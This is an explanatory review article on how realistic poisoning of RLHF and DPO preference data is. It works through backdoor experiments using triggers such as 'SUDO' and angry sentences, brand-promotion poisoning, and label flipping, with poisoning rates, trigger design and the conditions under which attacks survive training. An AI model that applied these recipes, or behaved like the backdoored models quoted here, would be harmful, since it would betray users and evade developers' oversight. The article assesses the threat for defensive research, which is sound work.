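# How realistic is the poisoning of preference data used to align AI models?

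## How preference data is collected and how it shapes a model

To create preference data, a person, or an AI model standing in for one, reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, collect many of these choices and train on them in the later stages of building a model. They do this to teach the model qualities that nobody has managed to write down as a rule, such as what makes an explanation helpful or when a refusal is sensible rather than annoying.

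The method depends on the choices being honest. Preference poisoning means deliberately adding or altering choices to change what a model learns. For instance, an attacker could make the model praise a certain company, or drop its safety rules for anyone who types a secret word. Researchers have done both in the laboratory. Whether anyone could do the same to a commercial model depends on who makes the data, how they make it, and what developers do with it afterwards.

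### From a prompt to a label

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a vast body of text. This alone doesn't make it good at conversation, so developers next train it on example dialogues, a step called supervised fine-tuning. They usually train it on preference data after that.

Suppose the prompt comes from a former tenant whose landlord has kept the deposit. The model writes two answers, which differ because it picks each word partly at random. Developers sometimes take the second answer from another model. One answer explains how to send a written demand and how small-claims courts work. The other suggests going back to change the locks. An annotator (a person paid to compare, rate or write model answers) marks the first as better. The prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer form one preference pair.

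Annotators control more of the preference data in some collection setups than in others. Rando and Tramèr (2023) point out in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* that, in a public dataset Anthropic released in 2022, the same annotator wrote the prompt and ranked the two answers. An annotator with both jobs can choose the subject, insert an odd word into the prompt and then label the result falsely. Rando and Tramèr suggest giving the two jobs to different people, so that a dishonest ranker could falsify only the label.

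Many datasets record more than which answer was preferred. In HelpSteer3, a public dataset of 40,000 answer pairs, each pair has a score from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), according to *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on a family of Nvidia models.

### Turning labels into scores

Training requires far more judgements than people could supply. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) therefore uses the pairs to train an automatic grader, called a reward model. This second model, often a language model with a new final layer, takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. Developers train it until its scores agree with the annotators' choices as closely as possible, and then train the language model to write answers that earn high scores.

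A formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, connects the numbers to the choices:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here r(A) is the score of answer A. If the small-claims answer scores 2.0 and the change-the-locks answer scores 0.5, the gap is 1.5 and the formula gives about 0.82, meaning the reward model predicts that about 82 in 100 annotators would pick the first answer. The prediction depends only on the gap, so scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same result.

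Training then lowers the following loss, averaged over all pairs:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

With the scores above, an honest label gives a loss of 0.20. If the annotator lies and marks the bad answer as chosen, the loss is 1.70. Each pair moves the scores with a force equal to one minus the probability that the reward model gave to the recorded choice. That force is 0.18 for the honest label and 0.82 for the false one, so the label the model considered unlikely has more than four times the effect.

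Honest labels counteract false ones, though. If ten annotators judge this pair and nine pick the good answer, the loss is lowest at a score gap of about 2.2. If two of the nine then pick the bad answer instead, the best gap falls to about 0.85, and the good answer still scores higher. The bad answer scores higher only when most of the labels are false.

An attacker who targets a subject with few honest labels can outnumber them with a small number of false ones. Suppose a dataset has 100,000 preference pairs, of which 200 concern a certain drug. An attacker who adds 300 false pairs about the drug controls 0.3% of the enlarged dataset but 60% of the pairs about the drug. Researchers usually report the poisoning rate, the share of all preference pairs that the attacker controls, which can obscure this concentration. Small poisoning rates can matter because of this concentration, although reward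 models also generalize from other subjects, so 60% of the relevant pairs may not be enough to control the scores.

### Training on the pairs

Early RLHF systems used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The language model answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and PPO adjusts the language model slightly to make high-scoring answers more likely. Training maximises the average score minus a penalty, which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence multiplied by τ, a number that sets how strict the penalty is. The divergence measures how far the model's word probabilities have drifted from those of the starting model. An attacker has little influence at this stage because, as Rando and Tramèr observe, a dishonest annotator can neither choose what the model writes nor label it. Their own attack assumes that developers reuse the annotators' prompts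 here. Newer systems use relatives of PPO. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), Nvidia used group relative policy optimisation, which grades each answer against others to the same prompt. The model wrote 16 answers per prompt, and the reward model compared each with the next in a circle, which takes 16 comparisons instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair.

Best-of-N training is simpler. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) had a model write 32 answers to each prompt, kept the one that the reward model scored highest, fine-tuned the model on these winners, and ran the cycle three times. This selection magnifies small biases. If one answer in twenty praises a brand, a batch of 32 will contain at least one that does about 81% of the time, and a reward model that scores praise for the brand higher will pick it. Selection can't have this effect if the model never praises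 the brand. Baumgärtner and colleagues also used the preferred answers from the preference pairs for supervised fine-tuning, so their poisoned pairs entered training twice, as text to imitate and as judgements.

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, does without a separate reward model. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, set out the derivation. The penalised objective that PPO pursues has a known best solution: a model that gives each answer its old probability times e^(r/τ), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving for r shows that an answer's reward equals τ times the logarithm of its new probability over its old one, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both answers in a pair share a prompt, so that term cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Putting the rest into the Bradley-Terry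 loss gives

loss = −log sigmoid(τ × [log(π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)) − log(π(rejected)/π₀(rejected))])

where π is the model in training and π₀ a frozen copy of the starting model. Each pair now acts on the language model itself, making the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. In theory DPO and RLHF end at the same model. In practice a false label has a shorter route under DPO, because no separate grader has to absorb it first and the model writes no fresh answers along the way.

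### Where the labels come from

Preference data traditionally comes from hired annotators. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model, describes partnerships with "data work platforms" whose workers do "preference selection" among other jobs. ConductAtlas' *Provision record* reproduces the passage. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) lists human-preference data among the material used later in training for the Gemini 3 Pro family, and separately mentions data directly from Google's workforce. OpenAI reports in its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that it and its vendors create data to improve the model on many tasks, but it does not describe preference data separately.

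Product users are a second source of data. In its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic lists "preference data used during reinforcement learning" as part of the corpus and says that chats may enter training when a user presses a thumbs or feedback button or otherwise gives permission. OpenAI and Google also train on user conversations, subject to privacy settings and consent rules. None of the three companies explains whether a response rated thumbs-down is ever paired with a preferred one. If a chat is instead used as an example to imitate or as a source of prompts, its author has a different kind of influence than someone whose rating is used as preference data.

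Public votes provide preference data more directly. On the Arena website, visitors compare answers from two models and vote. The operators have released 140,000 of these comparisons, and Nvidia used a subset, together with HelpSteer3 and synthetic safety data, to train the reward model for Nemotron 3 Nano. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, one of the two that Baumgärtner and colleagues poisoned, uses votes from Reddit. Its compilers inferred 349,000 training pairs from up- and down-votes there.

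A developer can download preference labels that somebody else collected. The reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade* was trained on 82,000 pairs, of which about 50,000 came from HelpSteer3 and its predecessor HelpSteer2. Nvidia's team generated the rest, partly by giving a strong model a slightly off-topic prompt so that it would produce a plausible but bad answer. Downloading labels saves the cost of annotation, but the developer has to trust both the original annotators and whoever has handled the files since.

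In the pipelines that developers describe openly, AI models called judges now do much of the comparing and scoring of answers in place of human annotators. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a fully open model, also describes a way to label preference pairs without a judge, in which the developers take a stronger model's answer as chosen and a much weaker model's as rejected. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the DPO data for Olmo 3 contained 125,000 pairs of this kind, another 125,000 that a GPT model judged, and 10,000 built from longer conversations. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek dropped reward models that output only a number and had the model itself grade answers against written criteria, with "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations". *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning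 for Language Models* (2026) finds similar criteria in the pipelines of three other Chinese model families, Kimi K2, GLM-5 and Qwen3, and notes that developers often document the practice only partly.

The shift towards AI judges has not ended the collection of new preference data. Nvidia used RLHF for *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026), with a training mix that included "newly collected preference data". Nvidia did not specify who supplied this data in its description of that training stage.

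The largest AI companies usually disclose little about their preference data. The public summaries from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google omit the number of preference pairs, the names of labelling firms, the split between human and AI labels, and how labels are checked. The *Anthropic Transparency Report*, part of an index of developer openness from Stanford CRFM, records that Anthropic uses internal teams and various outside vendors and treats further details as proprietary. The report, which covers Claude 4, scores Anthropic zero for disclosure of the sources of human-made data, the instructions to workers, and workers' pay and location.

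The three public summaries exist because the European Union's AI Act requires them. The EU's template has headings for crawled, licensed, user and synthetic data but none for preference labels, which partly explains the lack of information about them. The summaries also give little detail under the headings that the template does include. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a grading project at Trinity College Dublin, gives the summary for GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. The summary for Claude Opus 5 gets a C and a D+, and the one for DeepSeek-V4 gets a D+ on both counts. Outsiders who want to estimate the risk can inspect the data behind Olmo 3 in some detail, but they have to guess about the models that most people use.

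### What counts as preference poisoning

Studies assume attackers with different powers. Baumgärtner and colleagues, who use the term "preference poisoning", assume an attacker who adds new pairs to a dataset that others will download. Rando and Tramèr's attacker is an annotator who writes prompts and ranks answers. Kusaka and colleagues' attacker can only flip labels on pairs that someone else wrote, which they consider arguably the most realistic case.

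Attackers also differ in their aims. Some want to change the model's behaviour generally, such as making it speak more warmly about a brand in every conversation. Others want a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. In Rando and Tramèr's experiments, the usual trigger was the word "SUDO" at the end of a harmful request. They falsely labelled harmful answers as better when the word was present, while honest labels still favoured harmless answers when it was absent. A backdoor suits an attacker with few labels because honest annotators have no reason to type the trigger, so their labels don't outnumber the attacker's on prompts that contain it. It is also hard to notice because it leaves ordinary behaviour intact.

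Honest annotators also make mistakes and disagree, which produces wrong or inconsistent labels that researchers call label noise. This noise does less damage than its volume suggests. If a fifth of all labels flipped at random, the 82% preference in the earlier example would fall to about 69% and the score gap from 1.5 to about 0.8, but the better answer would still score higher. Poisoned labels all shift the model in the same direction, on prompts the attacker selected, so a pipeline that tolerates 20% random noise may still fail against a much smaller number of them.

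Poisoning web text is a separate threat. The attacker publishes pages and hopes that a developer's crawler collects them for the first stage of training, where the model learns to imitate text. Anyone can publish a page, but it will be a tiny part of a corpus like that of Claude Opus 5, which has more than ten trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). Preference datasets are far smaller, so each item has more influence, but most ways of adding to them require an account, a job or a popular dataset.

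The term "poisoning" also doesn't cover a customer who deliberately fine-tunes a model to behave badly, because that customer controls all of the added training data and affects only their own copy. Experiments with this kind of fine-tuning show how easily training can undo safety behaviour, but not whether an outsider could corrupt the copy that everyone else uses. Jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a finished model into ignoring its rules, are not poisoning either, because they involve no training.

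### What a real attack would need

An attacker outside the laboratory has to meet five conditions, and an experiment usually grants several of them at the outset.

1. The attacker needs access to the labelling. That could mean a job with a labelling firm, a crowd of user accounts, write access to a public dataset, or influence over an AI judge. Control over prompts and answers is worth much more than control over labels alone.

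2. The false labels have to pass the checks. A preference is harder to prove wrong than a fact. Even without poisoning, one of Rando and Tramèr's reward models agreed with the recorded human choice on only 73% of unseen pairs, so a filter that discarded every disagreement would throw away more than a quarter of the data. On the other hand, a worker who errs in the same direction every time leaves a pattern.

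3. The labels that get through need enough weight in training. Laboratory attacks have mostly used poisoning rates between about 0.5% and 5%. One percent of the Olmo 3 preference data would be 2,600 pairs, and one percent of the *Nemotron-Cascade* set 820. Developers also filter, mix and reweight their sources, and an outsider cannot see the total.

4. The effect has to survive later training and testing. DeepSeek trained more than ten specialist models for DeepSeek-V4 and then taught a single model to imitate them all, so a flaw in one specialist would have to carry across. Survival is certainly possible for habits that nobody intended. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* traces a tendency to agree with users that more than doubled during DPO and persisted through the reinforcement learning that followed.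 A planted behaviour faces release tests as well, although testers who do not know a trigger are unlikely to type it.

5. The benefit has to be worth the cost. Baumgärtner and colleagues suggest that marketing teams might want a model to praise their products or run down a competitor's. Against that stand the price of the labels, the risk of dismissal or prosecution, and a wait of months before the attacker learns whether anything worked. Someone who only wants harmful answers for personal use can try a jailbreak today, or download an open model and fine-tune it. Poisoning makes most sense for an attacker who wants to change what other people's chatbots tell them, or who wants a dependable key to a closed model that resists jailbreaks.

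## Experiments that poison a reward model and then apply reinforcement learning

In the RLHF pipelines that researchers have attacked, false labels must change the reward model's scores in one round of training, and those scores must then change what the language model writes in a second. The first step is easy, since a few hundred false pairs can reverse a reward model's scores on the prompts an attacker targets. The second step often fails, and whether these attacks are realistic depends mostly on the conditions under which it fails.

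The best-known experiments date from 2023 and 2024 and used models that are now several generations old. Two newer papers repeat parts of them on more recent open models. One reports success at a poisoning rate of 1% and the other reports failure at 5%, so their results seem at first to conflict.

### A secret word in the harmlessness data

Rando and Tramèr simulated a dishonest annotator by editing a random share of the roughly 42,500 pairs in the harmlessness part of Anthropic's 2022 dataset. In each selected pair, they added "SUDO" to the end of the prompt and swapped the chosen and rejected answers. They then fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA-2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, on the preferred answers, built reward models from the fine-tuned models, and ran PPO for one pass over the prompts.

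The reward models were tested on about 2,200 unseen pairs by counting how often they scored the harmless answer higher, first with the original prompts and then with the trigger added.

| Poisoning rate | False pairs (approx.) | 7B accuracy, no trigger | 7B accuracy, with trigger | 13B accuracy, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 212 | 74.5% | 42.5% | 45.1% |
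| 1% | 425 | 74.6% | 42.3% | 42.0% |
| 3% | 1,280 | 74.1% | 38.2% | 29.5% |
| 4% | 1,700 | 74.0% | 30.4% | 31.4% |
| 5% | 2,130 | 74.4% | 28.2% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 4,253 | 74.1% | 27.2% | 28.4% |

A reward model that ignored the question would score 50%. One that always reversed its usual choice when the trigger was present would score about 27%, because the unpoisoned 7B model is right 73% of the time. Adding 212 false pairs moves the smaller model most of the way to a full reversal, and making 5% of the pairs false moves it almost all the way. Accuracy without the trigger doesn't fall, so a developer who checked only the usual test score wouldn't notice the poisoning.

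Six other trigger strings, one of them a single dollar sign, gave similar results. Choosing the pairs carefully did not help much either. When Rando and Tramèr poisoned only the conversations with the largest gap between the harmless and the harmful answer, the 7B model's accuracy at a poisoning rate of 0.5% was 49%, slightly worse for the attacker than random selection.

They then tested the finished language models on 224 prompts, with and without the trigger, and had an unpoisoned reward model score the answers for harm. For both model sizes, the backdoor appeared at a poisoning rate of 5% and grew stronger at 10%. It was mostly absent below 5%. One test prompt asked whether it would be best to run over a person blocking the car. With the trigger added, the 7B model answered "Please don't do this" when trained at 4% poisoning and "Run them over!" when trained at 10%.

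PPO resisted small amounts of poison, but when enough of the data was poisoned for the backdoor to work, the trigger made the model give harmful answers even on subjects that the poisoned pairs had not covered. Supervised fine-tuning on the same data, without PPO, did not have this effect, so Rando and Tramèr attribute the spread to reinforcement learning.

The poor quality of the answers limits what can be concluded from these results. Many of the "harmful" replies are only a few words long, such as "Got it!", and would not help someone seeking dangerous instructions. At a 10% poisoning rate, both models answered some harmful prompts that lacked the trigger with only an ellipsis. Rando and Tramèr describe their PPO setup as brittle, and a commercial developer would presumably not release a model in that condition, poisoned or not.

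### Why the final model changes so much less

Reward-model accuracy does not explain why the language model behaved safely at 4% poisoning but not at 5%. The 7B reward model was wrong on about 70% of triggered pairs at 4% and about 72% at 5%.

This is partly because accuracy records only which answer scored higher, not by how much. Rando and Tramèr found that the gap in favour of harmful answers kept growing with the poisoning rate. PPO weighs that gap against the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Suppose the starting model gives a harmful answer to 2% of triggered prompts and refuses the rest. Under the e^(r/τ) rule for the best solution of PPO's objective, a reward model that favours harmful answers by 1τ would raise their share to only 5%, while reward models with the same accuracy that favour them by 4τ and 6τ would raise it to 53% and 89%.

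PPO also learns only from answers that the language model writes. In the example above, a poisoning rate of 0.5% puts 212 triggered prompts into the PPO stage. With one answer to each, the model would write about four harmful answers in the whole run, compared with about 43 at a rate of 5%. Meanwhile, it is rewarded for refusing on tens of thousands of ordinary prompts, and can easily learn to refuse on the few triggered ones too. Rando and Tramèr also suggest that the extra triggered prompts help the model discover the rewarded behaviour.

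One of their variations separates these effects. At a poisoning rate of 3%, the attack failed after one pass of PPO and succeeded after two. Both runs used the same reward model, so it was already good enough for the attack, and the language model just needed more training. The strength of the reward model also matters, because two passes at 3% produced a weaker backdoor than one pass at 5%, even though they showed the language model more triggered prompts (about 2,550 versus about 2,130).

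Another variation poisoned only conversations about murder. This also worked at a poisoning rate of 3%, but the backdoor had little effect on other harmful topics. An attacker with a narrower goal can therefore poison a smaller share of the data.

Rando and Tramèr call the rates their attack needs "likely impractical". They don't calculate a cost, but a 5% rate means falsifying one comparison in every twenty, or more than 2,000 in this fairly small dataset. They suggest that RLHF resists poisoning because it already has to tolerate disagreement among annotators. Their results fit this idea poorly, or at least don't show that the reward model is tolerant, since 212 labels were enough to mislead it and the resistance came from PPO.

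Other researchers have found the same gap between a learned preference and actual behaviour. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) describes false preferences as affecting the trained model less directly and less predictably than false numerical rewards do. Some of the gap remains even under DPO. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), the preference that models learned from 10% poisoned pairs carried over only partly to what they wrote.

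### Praise for a brand, without a trigger

A secret trigger word wouldn't help a company that wants good publicity, so Baumgärtner and colleagues tried to make a model bring up a chosen name in all its conversations. They ran 24 attacks, with a positive and a negative version for each of six targets (Antifa, Coca-Cola, Pfizer, Planned Parenthood, refugees and Shell) on each of two datasets.

To create the false data, they had Google's PaLM 2 rewrite good answers from the dataset so that each mentioned the target with the intended attitude. They added 3,500 pairs to the Stanford set of Reddit votes, a poisoning rate of 1%, and 2,000 pairs to the helpfulness part of Anthropic's dataset, which they count as 4.6%. In half or more of the added pairs, the planted answer was marked as better than one that the original voters or annotators had rejected. The other pairs trained the reward model to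 give lower scores to mentions with the wrong attitude. These were necessary because without them the reward models gave high scores to almost any mention of the target, so a company that poisoned the data to get praise might have got criticism instead.

The reward model, a FLAN-T5 with 3 billion parameters, learned to prefer the planted answers. On Anthropic's data, an unpoisoned reward model scored a positive planted answer above the good original in 31% of comparisons and a negative one in 14%. Poisoning raised these rates to 95% and 80%. On the Reddit data, the rate rose from 62% to 91% for positive answers and from 67% to 89% for negative ones. The change there is smaller because the unpoisoned model already tended to favour the planted answers, which may be because PaLM 2 writes more smoothly than the average Reddit user. Accuracy on ordinary pairs stayed at about 72% on both datasets.

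The bias was fairly imprecise. A reward model that had learned to favour praise of Coca-Cola on Anthropic's data also scored praise of Pepsi above the original answer 86% of the time.

Baumgärtner and colleagues then ran three rounds of best-of-N training on an 11-billion-parameter FLAN-T5. They counted an attack as successful if the mentions the attacker wanted kept increasing and reached at least 10% of replies. Of the 24 attacks, 18 succeeded. The table shows seven of the 24, including three of the six failures.

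| Target and attitude | Dataset | Reward model scores planted answer above original | Wanted mentions before best-of-N | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coca-Cola, positive | Anthropic | 97.0% | 7.9% | 55.5% | 97.4% | 99.9% |
| Refugees, positive | Anthropic | 95.4% | 3.1% | 20.2% | 78.6% | 99.7% |
| Planned Parenthood, negative | Anthropic | 91.9% | 2.4% | 10.9% | 43.2% | 75.2% |
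| Pfizer, negative | Anthropic | 77.1% | 0.6% | 0.7% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Pfizer, positive | Reddit | 94.6% | 29.8% | 96.1% | 99.7% | 99.5% |
| Coca-Cola, positive | Reddit | 94.0% | 3.2% | 3.8% | 5.4% | 6.1% |
| Shell, negative | Reddit | 91.6% | 5.3% | 6.6% | 4.0% | 3.0% |

In the successful cases, the behaviour grows much faster than in any of Rando and Tramèr's experiments, for reasons that have little to do with the reward model. Because there is no trigger, the behaviour can be rewarded on every prompt in the dataset. Best-of-N selection then magnifies even rare mentions. The model had also already been trained on the planted answers during supervised fine-tuning, where they made up 2.3% of the examples on Anthropic's data and 5.1% on Reddit's.

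That head start seems to matter a great deal. Every attack succeeded when the fine-tuned model already produced the wanted mention more than 5.3% of the time. Negative attacks on Anthropic's data started at rates of 0.3% to 2.4%, and positive ones at 3.1% to 13.9%, which probably explains much of why praise was easier to plant than criticism. Below 5.3%, the results were mixed. The attacks for refugees on Anthropic's data and for Coca-Cola on Reddit's started at almost the same rate, with reward models of similar strength, but one ended near 100% and the other at 6%, a difference that nothing in the results explains.

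Baumgärtner and colleagues conclude that an attacker who could poison only the reward model would probably succeed only with names that the clean model already mentions more than 5.3% of the time, though they didn't run that experiment. If they are right, the attack would work for few brands, because hardly any company comes up in one out of twenty answers on random subjects.

The successful attacks would be easy to notice. Testing would quickly expose a chatbot that praises Coca-Cola in 99.9% of its replies, including replies about tax or grammar. Baumgärtner and colleagues acknowledge that the attack can be "over-aggressive" and suggest limiting the mentions to certain prompts, which they leave to future work. An attacker cannot control how many rounds the developer will run, so it would be difficult to aim for a less noticeable rate, such as 5%.

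### Flipping labels and nothing else

Many annotators do not control the prompts or the answers. In *RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), the attacker could only reverse existing labels. The attack aimed to make the model write longer answers, which cost more because providers usually charge by the token.

Their method, RankPoison, selects which labels in a dataset to reverse. It finds pairs in which the annotators preferred the shorter answer, keeps those where an unpoisoned reward model gives the two answers similar scores, and picks the ones with the greatest difference in length. The second step is meant to protect the model's safety training, so that the attack doesn't show up as a general decline. Wang and colleagues reversed 5% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset of about 330,000 pairs, and trained a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters using PPO.

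The poisoned model gave a longer answer than the clean one on 73% of test prompts, and the average length rose from 63 to 86 tokens. Its rate of harmful answers rose a little, from 7.4% to 9.9%. Reversing labels at random among pairs with a shorter preferred answer raised the average length to only 74 tokens, but raised the harmful rate to 13.7%. RankPoison had no useful effect at a poisoning rate of 1% and needed at least 3%.

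The study also tested a backdoor, with questions containing the word "How" as the trigger. The backdoor worked, but it also affected prompts without the trigger. The model's answers became longer on 70% of prompts with the trigger and 54% of prompts without it, and the share of harmful answers to prompts without it rose from 8.5% to 14.3%.

RankPoison is interesting mainly because its supervised fine-tuning data was clean, so the poison entered only through the reward model and still affected the final model. The poisoned reward model scored the longer answer higher only 50% of the time, up from 42%, which is a weak preference compared with the other experiments. This was probably enough because answers already vary in length, so PPO only has to make long ones somewhat more common, whereas it would have to discover harmful answers in a model that refuses.

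The attacker in this experiment is weaker than Rando and Tramèr's in one respect but much stronger in another. An annotator sees only the pairs an employer assigns, while the RankPoison attacker chooses from all the pairs in the dataset. The attacker also uses a clean reward model, which Wang and colleagues admit would be hard to obtain in practice. Somebody who edits a public dataset before others download it could choose from all the pairs. The random version, which had a smaller effect and did more damage, is probably a better guide to what an ordinary annotator could do.

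Some reported figures for this kind of attacker are lower. *SAFER* (2025), a paper on the inner workings of reward models, cites work by Wu and colleagues (2024) that manipulated models by reversing only 0.3% of the labels. That attack selected labels by gradients or by a measure of distance, so it too needs a wide choice of pairs. A low rate for misleading a reward model is unsurprising given Rando and Tramèr's 0.5%, and it is little evidence of how the language model trained afterwards will behave.

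### Anger as a trigger

The trigger "SUDO" suits an attacker who intends to type it, but it can't be used to influence strangers, who will never type it by accident. In *GREAT*, Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025) designed a backdoor that other people would set off themselves. The poisoned model is meant to help users who make violent requests in an angry tone and refuse everyone else.

Since people express anger in many ways, the backdoor has to respond to sentences that weren't in the training data. The team had GPT-4.1 write more than 5,000 angry sentences on subjects from sport to family disputes. They converted the sentences into numerical representations, grouped similar ones, and used the most central sentence of each group as a trigger. They used 100 triggers, about four times each, at a poisoning rate of 1%, and 2,000 triggers at 10%. As in Rando and Tramèr's attack, they added triggers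 to prompts in Anthropic's harmlessness data and reversed the labels.

Most of their experiments used DPO, but they also ran PPO on two small models, Gemma-2B and Llama-3.2-3B. With 1% poisoning, the models gave harmful answers to 57% and 66% of violent requests that came with an angry sentence that was not in the training data. With 10%, the figures were 69% and 75%.

For comparison, Dutta and colleagues trained the same models with "SUDO" as the trigger. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the trigger produced harmful answers on about 62% of violent prompts in both models. This seems to contradict Rando and Tramèr, who needed 5% with the same trigger and data.

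Much of the contradiction goes away when we look at how the models behaved without a working trigger. The "SUDO" models had learned nothing about anger, yet they gave harmful answers to 42% and 44% of violent requests that came with an angry sentence. If that is roughly the background rate, the word "SUDO" added about 20 percentage points, and the training on angry sentences added 15 to 22. The test for unintended harm had a similar result. It used 200 inputs that were supposed to get safe answers, only 50 of them violent requests, and the poisoned PPO models gave harmful answers to between 44 and 50 of the 200. These models were not very safe to begin with, and a backdoor has less to overcome in a model that often complies anyway. The background rate is only an estimate because the PPO results include no unpoisoned model.

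The poison was also more concentrated than the overall rate suggests, because Dutta and colleagues placed it only on violent prompts. The dataset has 8,578 of these, so poisoning 1% of the whole dataset, or about 425 pairs, means poisoning 5% of the violent ones. They also tested only on violent prompts. Their setup is similar to Rando and Tramèr's single-topic attack, which also needed a lower overall rate than their general attack.

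*GREAT* does convincingly show that the trigger need not be a fixed word. Its carefully chosen triggers beat "SUDO" by 15 to 26 points in every PPO comparison on unseen angry sentences. An attack on strangers would need to work on unseen sentences like these, although an attacker with this particular goal would have to want people they have never met to commit violence.

### A newer test that mostly fails

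In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), Sanderson, Wang and colleagues came closest to a modern replication of Rando and Tramèr. They used the same harmlessness data with Llama-3 8B and three sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Their trigger was an ordinary sentence rather than a strange word. They also judged success more strictly, by reading the answers and counting those that complied with the harmful request.

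Sanderson and colleagues studied the effect of poisoning more than one stage of training. They first poisoned only the supervised fine-tuning data, which included 4,500 refusals. Corrupting 2% of those refusals, or 90 examples, made the model comply with over 90% of triggered requests. Clean PPO training then reduced that rate to nearly zero.

Next they left the fine-tuning data clean and poisoned only the preference pairs used for the reward model and PPO. Even at a 5% poisoning rate, the attack almost never worked.

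Poisoning both the fine-tuning data and the reward model worked well on the larger models. The backdoor from fine-tuning was apparently dormant after PPO with a clean reward model, but a reward model that favoured harmful answers to triggered prompts kept it active. Only Qwen3 1.7B resisted the combined attack.

Sanderson and colleagues label the grid of measurements behind the second result as Qwen3 1.7B, the model they elsewhere call entirely resistant, so it is unclear how far its measurements apply to larger models. But a separate run on Llama-3 8B supports the same conclusion. In that run, the team used one trigger in the fine-tuning data and a different one in 3% of the preference pairs, and the second trigger had almost no effect on the final model.

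These results cast doubt on a footnote in Rando and Tramèr's paper, which states, without giving figures, that the attack also works when the supervised fine-tuning data is clean. Their own experiments had included the poisoned answers in that data "out of simplicity". Sanderson and colleagues found that the attack did not work with clean data at the same 5% poisoning rate. Of the several differences between the two setups, the 4,500 refusals are probably the most important, because a model trained to refuse will rarely write the harmful answer that PPO needs to reward.

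The experiments suggest that poisoning the reward model alone can amplify something the language model already does, such as writing at length, but does not easily create a behaviour that the model almost never shows. To create one, the attacker also seems to need examples of the behaviour in the supervised fine-tuning data. This is easier if the developer fine-tunes on the preferred answers from the preference pairs, as Rando and Tramèr, Baumgärtner and colleagues, and Dutta and colleagues all did, because the same false pairs then poison both the fine-tuning data and the reward model.

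### What the attackers were allowed to do

The experiments give their attackers quite different powers, and a poisoning rate means little without them.

| Experiment | Prompts | Answers | Poison also in supervised fine-tuning? | Result after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | Adds a trigger word | Cannot change them | Yes | Works from 5%, or from 3% with a second pass or a single topic |
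| Baumgärtner and colleagues | Reuses existing ones | Writes new ones | Yes | 18 of 24 attacks work, at 1% or 4.6% |
| Wang and colleagues | Cannot change them | Cannot change them | No | Longer answers from 3% |
| Dutta and colleagues | Adds an angry sentence | Cannot change them | Yes | Works at 1%, with a high background rate of harm |
| Sanderson and colleagues | Adds an ordinary sentence | Writes them only for fine-tuning | In some runs | Fails at 5% unless fine-tuning is poisoned too |

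All five attackers control the labels on their poisoned pairs. The greatest additional power is writing the answers, which lets an attacker show the model exactly what to do. Annotators hired to compare answers don't normally write them, so Baumgärtner and colleagues' attacker is much more plausible as someone who uploads data to a public collection than as a hired annotator.

An attacker can add a trigger to the prompt only if the annotation job includes writing prompts. The simulations are somewhat unfair to such an attacker, who in practice could write prompts for the attack, see how the model answered and adjust. Rando and Tramèr could only edit existing conversations between other people and a different model, and they note that an attack during live data collection might behave differently.

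None of the experiments tests whether an attacker could get the access they assume. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025), which describes a similar attack on image generators, is unusually explicit about this, calling access to the annotators "a stated premise of our threat model, not a verifiable fact".

### Assumptions the experiments share

Nobody in these experiments checks the labels before training, except in separate tests of particular defences. Rando and Tramèr acknowledge this, and correctly add that a developer cannot simply discard pairs with harmful prompts, because harmlessness training needs them. However, several hundred prompts ending in "SUDO" would be easy to find by sorting the prompts by their last word. The angry sentences in *GREAT* and the word "How" would be much harder to find.

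It matters more that each team ran reinforcement learning on prompts from the same dataset that had supplied the preference pairs. Rando and Tramèr call this a crucial assumption, and for their attack it is. If the developer used fresh prompts for PPO, the word "SUDO" would never appear in them, so the reward model's backdoor would never be activated and the model would never be rewarded for obeying it. A natural trigger avoids this problem because some fresh prompts will be angry or contain "How" anyway, and an attack without a trigger avoids it completely. None of the five experiments used separate prompts, so this reasoning is untested.

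They also train each model once, on a fixed set of labels. In a commercial pipeline, developers may collect new comparisons of the trained model's answers and train again. Honest annotators would then see any behaviour that appears in ordinary conversations, so they would mark down a model that kept bringing up Coca-Cola, and their labels would counteract the poisoned ones. They would not see a backdoor unless they happened to use the secret trigger word. Repeated training should therefore work better against the advertising attack than against the backdoor.

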